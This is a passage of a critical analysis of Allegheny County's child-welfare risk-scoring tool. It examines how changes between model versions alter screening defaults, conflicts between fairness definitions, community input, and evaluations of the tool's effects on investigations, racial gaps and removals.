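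| Date of the call | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 15 | none |
| December 2018 | 12 | none |
| November 2019 | low-risk label, no number | close without investigation |

In a little over a year, the family's score has fallen from 15, which was high under V1, to 12, and the default is now to close the referral. The score fell because of the choice of outcome, and the new default came entirely from a change in policy.

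This example keeps the placement scores fixed, but in reality each new model also ranks children differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the scores as strongly correlated across versions, but warn that a referral scoring 18 to 20 on V3 could have scored below 17 on the version that the screener saw. A different version could therefore have triggered a default to investigate that family.

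Many such changes can occur even when two versions are strongly correlated. If their underlying risk estimates had a correlation of 0.9 and followed bell curves, about 28% of the children who scored 18 or more on one version would score below 18 on the other. About 8% of all children would cross the cut-off in one direction or the other. The 0.9 is an assumption, and the real correlation could be higher or lower.

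The developers fitted four kinds of model to the same old referrals and applied the same cut-off to each, and their results support this point.

| Model | Referrals flagged high-risk | Flagged referrals with a removal within two years | Referrals flagged low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 23.4% | 35.4% | 9.2% |
| LASSO | 23.8% | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Random forest | 25.1% | 47.6% | 2.8% |
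| XGBoost | 26.2% | 46.2% | 2.9% |

Logistic regression and LASSO flagged almost the same share of referrals as high-risk, but not the same families. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all referrals that were flagged and followed by a removal, which is 11.3% for LASSO and 8.3% for logistic regression. So LASSO must have flagged at least 3% of referrals, all with a later removal, that logistic regression did not. By the same reasoning, logistic regression must have flagged at least 2.7% without a later removal that LASSO did not. The default would therefore differ for at least 5.7% of referrals, although the records about the families were identical.

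That comparison is extreme because this logistic regression was much less accurate than the other models. LASSO and the random forest were about equally accurate, and their high-risk flags could differ for as few as 1.3% of referrals. The true figure is probably higher, since two models can flag the same share of families without flagging the same families.

DHS wanted the tool to make screening more consistent. A score can help two screeners treat similar families alike on the same day, but a revision to the tool can lead them to treat the same family differently a year later. Families can't see their scores, so they can't find out whether a revision changed how they were treated. This inconsistency doesn't mean that the county should have kept V1.

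### Who outside the county had a say

DHS collected comments from the community before it launched V1. Hornby Zeller Associates, the evaluator the county hired, reported that community stakeholders remained positive after the launch and hoped the tool would make children safer. One service provider asked what the "disaster plan" was, and what would keep the project transparent if someone else took charge. The concern about transparency was reasonable, since the public record explains little about V3.

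The developers described their report on V2 as a way to keep informing the community about changes. It came out in April 2019, months after staff had started using the new version. Staff reactions influenced V2, but neither DHS nor the developers credit a parent or community group with any of the later revisions.

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, tried to find out what such people would want. The Allegheny tool prompted their work, and one of them, Alexandra Chouldechova, had already studied it with two of its developers. They interviewed 12 parents and social workers, who looked at pairs of cases on a screen and thought aloud about whether both should get the same result. They did this first without the model's predictions and then with them. The researchers also asked about three definitions of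 fairness:

- Under unawareness, the model doesn't use a sensitive attribute such as race.
- Under statistical parity, it flags the same share of each group as high-risk.
- Under equalized odds, it makes errors at the same rates in each group. It catches the same share of the truly high-risk families and wrongly flags the same share of the others.

These definitions can conflict. If $t$ is the share of high-risk families that the model catches, $f$ the share of other families that it wrongly flags, and $\pi_g$ the share of group $g$ that is truly high-risk, the share of the group that it flags is

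$$s_g = t\,\pi_g + f\,(1-\pi_g)$$

Suppose that the true positive rate $t$ is 55% and the false positive rate $f$ is 15% for both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If 25% of one group and 15% of the other are truly high-risk, the model flags 25% of the first group and 21% of the second. Statistical parity would require it to flag equal shares of both groups, so somebody has to choose between equalized odds and statistical parity.

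The twelve participants slightly preferred equalized odds, which is weak evidence of what the county's residents would prefer. On most of the paired cases, the participants agreed very little about which families the model should treat alike. This suggests that the county would need more than a few meetings to turn public views into a rule.

DHS had already chosen unawareness for race, which means leaving race out of the model's inputs. The developers compared V2's accuracy and removal rates by race, but those comparisons don't test equalized odds. To apply the participants' preferred test, the county would need to know which families are truly high-risk, and its evidence for that is mostly removals.

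A 2022 study by Stapleton, who also worked on the 2021 one, and other researchers found much more opposition. The study, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in the 2024 review, was based on seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of nonprofit agencies. Participants feared that predictive models would widen surveillance of families and perpetuate racism. They wanted models to exclude demographic factors and ZIP codes, and thought the money would do more good if families received it. They also wanted affected families to have more say in decisions about such tools.

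DHS replied that the concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that participants hadn't seen evidence that tools like this narrow racial gaps, and that some of their comments were about the child welfare system in general. The second point is reasonable, but the first is weaker because two of the three studies DHS cites as evidence date from 2023, after the discussion groups.

Evidence on racial gaps also doesn't answer the other objections. Participants were right that V2 uses the poverty rate of a family's ZIP code and the ages of parents and children. Whether the money should go to families and how much say families should have are questions about priorities. DHS treated the objections mainly as a sign of how hard it is to assure the public that algorithms won't be misused.

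## How investigations changed after the tool was introduced

DHS's case that the tool narrows racial gaps rests largely on comparisons of screening before and after August 2016. The county paid Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University for two evaluations, published in 2019 and 2023. Rittenhouse worked with two of the tool's developers on a third study, published in a journal in 2026. All three studies concern GPS referrals.

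| | Before | After | Size | Stand-in for the county without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 evaluation | January 2015 to July 2016 | December 2016 to May 2018 | 31,190 and 33,966 children | the earlier trend, from August 2013 |
| 2023 evaluation | January 2015 to July 2016 | 27 October 2019 to 31 March 2021 | about 31,000 and 20,000 children | CPS referrals |
| 2026 study | January 2010 to July 2016 | August 2016 to September 2019 | 79,725 referrals | referrals about White children, and CPS referrals |

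### Gains that faded under V1

In the 2019 evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince asked whether staff chose the right families to investigate. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then opened a case or linked the child to an existing case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They excluded August to November 2016 because the software at first scored a referral only if it recognised one of the children. A newborn whose parents had long county records got no score until the county dropped that rule at the end of November.

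The evaluators used an interrupted time series. They fitted a straight line to the monthly figures before the tool and let the line jump and change slope at the launch. In simplified form, if $Y_t$ is the accurate share of investigations in month $t$,

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\beta_2A_t+\beta_3A_t(t-t_0)+e_t$$

where $A_t$ is 0 before the launch month $t_0$ and 1 from then on, and $e_t$ is noise. The estimated effect $m$ months after the launch is $\beta_2+\beta_3m$, the distance between the new line and the old one. The full model has another break at the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania widened its definition of child abuse and its list of people who must report it.

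The accurate share rose by 10.2 percentage points at the launch (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.2). It then fell by 0.47 points a month, compared with 0.19 before the tool, so the gain shrank by about 0.28 points a month. About 6 points of the gain remained after 15 months, and at that pace it would have disappeared about three years after the launch. However, the faster decline could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

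A comparison of the two periods, adjusted for differences in the children and their households, gives a smaller gain of 2.9 points, from 43.7% to 46.6%. That is about 24 more accurate investigations a month among roughly 820 children. Nearly all of the gain was among White children, whose accurate share rose from 43.0% to 49.5%. The share for Black children stayed at about 45.5%.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) presents this result as a smaller racial disparity, because the county had previously opened cases more often for Black children. The figures could instead mean that staff became better at choosing which White families to investigate, but not which Black families. The accuracy measure is also flawed, because it counts a decision to investigate as accurate even if the investigator finds nothing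 wrong and an angry relative calls again a month later.

Decisions to close referrals did not improve. The share of closed referrals with no new report within 60 days fell by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.07). For children aged four to six, though, the share fell by 4.7 points at the launch (p = 0.007). The relaxed rule on field screens no longer covered these ages, so the drop probably resulted more from that rule than from the model. The rule's new triggers could not have made up for the change, since DHS says staff very rarely used the ones for home-schooled children and repeated referrals.

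It is unclear whether the tool raised or lowered the overall number of investigations. Staff investigated 48.2% of children before the tool and 46.2% afterwards. But the rate had been falling by 0.45 points a month, and it stopped falling around the launch. If that decline had continued, the rate in May 2018 would have been almost 10 points lower than it actually was. Compared with the earlier average instead, the adjusted rate fell by 3.1 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 0.4. The evaluators report a p-value of 0.017 for this fall, but their interval implies about 0.08.

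The earlier decline in the investigation rate is hard to project far into the future, because at that pace the county would have stopped investigating anybody within nine years. The number of children in General Protective Services (GPS) referrals also rose from about 1,600 to 1,900 a month. With a fixed number of investigators, the county would have to turn away a larger share of referrals as calls increased, and the investigation rate would level off when calls did. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepts that nobody knows whether the decline would have continued.

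### More high-risk and fewer low-risk investigations

The 2023 evaluation begins on the day after the county widened the low-risk protocol, so it compares the later form of the tool with no tool and excludes the three years in between. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for each child's age, race, sex and risk score, and for whether the family already had an open case.

According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, the county's summary of the evaluation, staff became 2 percentage points more likely to investigate a GPS referral. They investigated lower-risk children less often and higher-risk children much more often.

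Investigators then opened cases for a smaller share of the children they visited, a drop of 8 percentage points, or 20%. This would count as worse screening by the 2019 evaluation's measure. The department attributes the drop to other changes in county policy because case openings after CPS referrals, which staff must investigate whatever the score, also fell, by 18.4%. This is a good argument, but it weakens the 2019 finding that accuracy rose. That evaluation didn't use CPS referrals for comparison, so the rise could also reflect a change in how readily investigators opened cases.

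The department also reports fewer removals in the six months after an investigation (p < 0.001). It says removals after CPS referrals fell by less, a change that could be chance (p = 0.80). This contrast is weaker than it sounds because there are far fewer CPS referrals, so the same fall would be harder to detect among them. The summary includes no test of whether the two falls differ.

New reports fell for children in GPS referrals, except for those at the highest risk, and rose for children in CPS referrals. But about 12 of the 17 months came after the pandemic began, when many children were not seeing the teachers who might have reported them. The comparison with CPS referrals accounts for this only if the pandemic affected both kinds of referral in the same way. Schools made a similar share of each, 13% of GPS and 16% of CPS reports in the 2010–2019 sample, but lockdowns may have affected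 reports of neglect and physical abuse differently.

### What changed in 1,000 referrals

The 2023 evaluation's investigation rates for each protocol can be used to calculate how many of 1,000 typical GPS referrals would be investigated. The result is approximate because the rates are per child, not per referral.

| Group | Referrals | Rate before | Rate after | Change in investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
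| High-risk protocol | 254 | 51% | 82% | +79 |
| Low-risk protocol | 87 | 31% | 19% | −10 |
| Neither protocol | 659 | | | −49 |
| All | 1,000 | | | +20 |

The total comes from the 2-point rise in the overall investigation rate, and the figure for referrals under neither protocol is the remainder. It implies that the investigation rate for those referrals fell by about 7 points. This is consistent with the evaluators' raw figures, which show a 9-point fall for low-scoring children outside the protocols.

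About 79 more high-scoring families were investigated and 59 fewer others were, so at least 138 decisions changed, although the total number of investigations rose by only 20. Using the group sizes from before the tool, when the high-risk group was smaller and the low-risk group larger, the figures would be 68 more and 48 fewer. At the 2017 volume, this means 1,400 to 1,600 changed decisions a year. The true number is probably higher, because gains and losses within the same group cancel out.

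Around five in six of the lost investigations were in referrals that neither protocol covered, so closing them was not the default. Screeners may have found a mid-range score reassuring, or investigators may have had less time for these families because they were visiting the high-scoring ones. The second effect would not show up in a comparison of families on either side of the cut-off.

The shift under V1 was probably smaller. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures, the investigation rate for referrals that met the mandatory rule rose from 58% to 71%. About 240 of every 1,000 referrals met the rule, so the increase amounts to about 31 more investigations per 1,000 referrals. The two estimates use different scores and samples, so the comparison is rough.

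The 138 decisions reflect everything that changed between July 2016 and the later period, so they measure the tool's influence only if the other changes had little effect.

### The gap between Black and White children

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared referrals that included a Black child with referrals that included a White child and no Black child. They reasoned that any change affecting both groups equally would cancel out, leaving the effect of the tool on the gap:

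$$\Delta=(\bar y_{B,\text{after}}-\bar y_{B,\text{before}})-(\bar y_{W,\text{after}}-\bar y_{W,\text{before}})$$

After the tool was introduced, the share of referrals that staff investigated fell by 4.0 percentage points for Black children and by 0.7 points for White children. The gap between the two rates had been 10.9 points before the tool, and it narrowed by 3.3 points, or almost a third, mainly because staff investigated a smaller share of the referrals about Black children.

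Among the highest-scoring referrals, those that score 18 to 20 on V3, the gap in investigation rates between Black and White families was 9.2 points before the tool, after adjusting for the allegation, the reporter and the children's ages. It then fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. Staff investigated more of these referrals than before, and the gap narrowed because the increase was larger for White families. The default covers most of these referrals, so it probably caused much of the narrowing.

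When the researchers compared referrals with the same V3 score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool was introduced and fell by 3.1 points afterward, so about half of this unexplained gap remained.

These estimates changed between the June 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues and the published article. The draft put the fall in the overall gap at 19%, compared with 31% in the article. For the high-risk group, the draft reportedly put the fall at 83%, compared with 65% in the article. DHS cited the draft in its 2024 research review, so readers of that review will have a stronger impression of the default's effect than the final analysis supports.

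In the yearly estimates, the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly rebounded, so the average of 3.3 points probably overstates the effect by 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues don't explain the rebound. The reduction did last in the high-risk group, though.

The drop in 2016 is also hard to interpret, because the county used the tool for only five months of that year. According to a footnote in the study, the gap was already unusually small in the second quarter of 2016, just before the launch. Measured against that quarter, the later quarters show no clear fall. The study found no steady trend towards smaller gaps in the earlier years, so the low quarter may be noise, but it could also mean that some of the narrowing began without the tool.

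A smaller gap is an improvement only if the original gap was too large. To test this, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated "unwarranted" disparity, the difference in investigation rates between Black and White children who would have faced the same danger at home. They counted a child as in danger if, when left at home, the child was removed within six months. They could not observe this outcome for children whom staff investigated, so they could only calculate a range. The disparity was 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 afterwards. If courts remove Black children too readily, this method will wrongly count some of the remaining gap as warranted.

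The 2023 evaluation gives results in the same direction, with less certainty. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the racial gap in investigations fell by 32%, but doesn't mark that change as statistically significant. It does mark as significant a 92% reduction in the gap in case openings, compared with 15% for CPS referrals.

The department describes a "striking alignment" among these findings, the 2023 draft and the Colorado trial. But these findings and the 2023 draft use records from the same county over overlapping periods, so they do not independently confirm each other. The Colorado trial included few Black children.

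### Removals and screening errors

The tool can affect removals only by changing which families are investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared Black and White families before and after the launch and found that the gap in removals within three months of a referral fell by 1.9 points. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but another county policy could have caused it.

The researchers therefore subtracted any change in the removal gap after CPS referrals. The estimated fall in the gap barely changed, to 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap, but it became much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1. The sample is smaller because it starts in 2015, when the surviving CPS records begin. The 2023 draft reported that the removal gap fell by about 70%, but it counted only investigated families. The published version is more sensible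 because the tool changes which families are investigated.

The study also measured errors, counting a closed referral as a false negative if a court removed a child within six months and an investigation as a false positive if no removal followed in that time. The table gives results per 1,000 referrals about each race. The last two rows are published rates. The other rows are calculated from those rates and the published gap in investigations, assuming that both sets of figures cover the same referrals.

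| Per 1,000 GPS referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | 398 | 392 | 507 | 467 |
| Investigation, then removal | 28 | 36 | 79 | 55 |
| Investigation, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Closed, then removal | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |

Both kinds of error became less common for both races. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude from this that the tool narrowed the gap and made children of both races better off.

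A general decline in removals could explain the whole fall in false negatives, because when courts remove fewer children, fewer closed referrals count as false negatives. Staff investigate every CPS referral, so the false positive rate for these referrals is the share of children whom courts didn't remove. That share rose, which means that removals within six months of a CPS referral fell by about a quarter for White children and a fifth for Black children. False negatives among GPS referrals fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. According to the paper, this explanation can't be checked directly because staff never close CPS referrals, and the CPS figures cover fewer years.

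One finding supports the paper's interpretation. False negatives fell among high-scoring referrals but stayed about the same among the others, where a general decline should also have shown up. But investigating more families in a group leaves fewer closed referrals that could become false negatives, and investigating every family would leave none.

False positives, meaning investigations that led to no removal, fell by 4% for both races. This is more persuasive evidence of improvement because a decline in removals should have made false positives more common. The drop came from families with low and medium scores, whom staff investigated less often than before. Among high-scoring families, false positives increased.

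This increase was almost unavoidable because the default added many investigations, and even among the referrals that V2 flagged in the developers' test data, more than half had no removal within two years. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefit of avoiding errors elsewhere outweighs the harm of these extra investigations, partly because high-risk families may receive help at home. Evidence from families just above the cut-off supports their argument on injuries, but it also links investigations to more parents in jail.

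Staff's choices about which families to investigate seem to have improved more for White families, based on the calculated rows. The share of investigations that ended in removal rose from about 7% to 9% for White children and fell from about 16% to 12% for Black children. The general decline in removals would produce a similar fall for Black children, so their investigations were probably no better targeted than before. The 2019 evaluation used a different measure and also found a gain for White children but none for Black children.

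These rows are sensitive to small errors. If the investigation rate for White children before the tool had been half a point higher, the 28 would be 33. But the pattern also affects how to interpret the smaller removal gap, which seems to have narrowed through fewer removals of Black children and slightly more of White children.

The study also defined a false positive as an investigation that substantiated no allegation. By this measure, false positives fell by 18% for both races and in every score group, but rose among CPS referrals. This definition avoids the problems with using placement, but substantiation has little meaning for GPS referrals.

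### Differences between screeners

Rittenhouse and colleagues tested whether screening became more consistent by calculating the gap between Black and White referrals for each of the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 calls both before and after the launch. The variance of these gaps was 4.7 times as large before the launch as after it, and several screeners with very large gaps moved closer to the rest.

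A minimum of 20 calls is low for measuring a screener's racial gap. A screener who treats both races identically and handles ten referrals about each would often show a gap of 20 percentage points or more by chance. With 100 referrals about each race, the typical error is about 7 points. If some of the 29 screeners took few calls before the launch and many afterwards, the spread in gaps among screeners would have narrowed even if their judgment had not changed.

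Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince set the minimum at 350 referrals in each period, which left 11 screeners. The screeners' investigation rates became slightly more similar, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67), and a group this small could reveal only a large effect. This result therefore neither confirms nor rules out greater consistency, even though each screener's rate is reliable. The evidence for greater consistency comes from a larger group of screeners whose individual rates are noisy.

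The 2019 evaluation also found that before the tool was introduced, the 11 screeners and their colleagues both investigated about 48% of children. Afterwards, the 11 investigated 53% and the others 36%. Supervisors may have given the harder referrals to experienced staff, as some later told researchers, and the raw rates don't adjust for this. Still, the 17-point difference that appeared after the tool's introduction is much larger than any estimate of the tool's effect on the overall rate.

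### Other explanations for the changes

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes the results to the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes". The new requirement to make a formal recommendation could have changed screeners' decisions even without a score. This possibility matters most for the overall totals and for the 2023 evaluation, which covers the longest period.

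A general policy is less likely to explain the findings about high-scoring families, because it would have to affect White families with scores of 18 to 20 more than Black families with the same scores, and have a much weaker effect at lower scores. The relaxed rule on field screens is also unlikely to have caused the smaller racial gap, since the developers' earlier research suggests that relaxing it should have widened the gap.

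CPS referrals help to rule out causes that affected the whole agency, such as a change in how readily courts remove children. They are an imperfect comparison because they mostly allege abuse, not neglect. The CPS share of referrals also fell from about 21% to 18% between the periods of the 2023 evaluation. The tool can also affect CPS families indirectly, because investigators may have less time for them if they have to visit more high-scoring GPS families.

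The two developers who co-wrote the 2026 study have an interest in the tool's reputation. In the 2023 draft they stated that nobody had commissioned the analysis, and the published article reports the rebound, the weaker result for removals and the rise in high-risk false positives. Their ties matter more for choices readers can't see, such as which definitions of error they tried, and for the conclusion about welfare, which the figures for Black children don't fully support. DHS lets outside researchers apply for the same de-identified records, so a team with no stake in the tool could repeat the analysis and publish the investigation rate for each score group, which the article shows only in charts.
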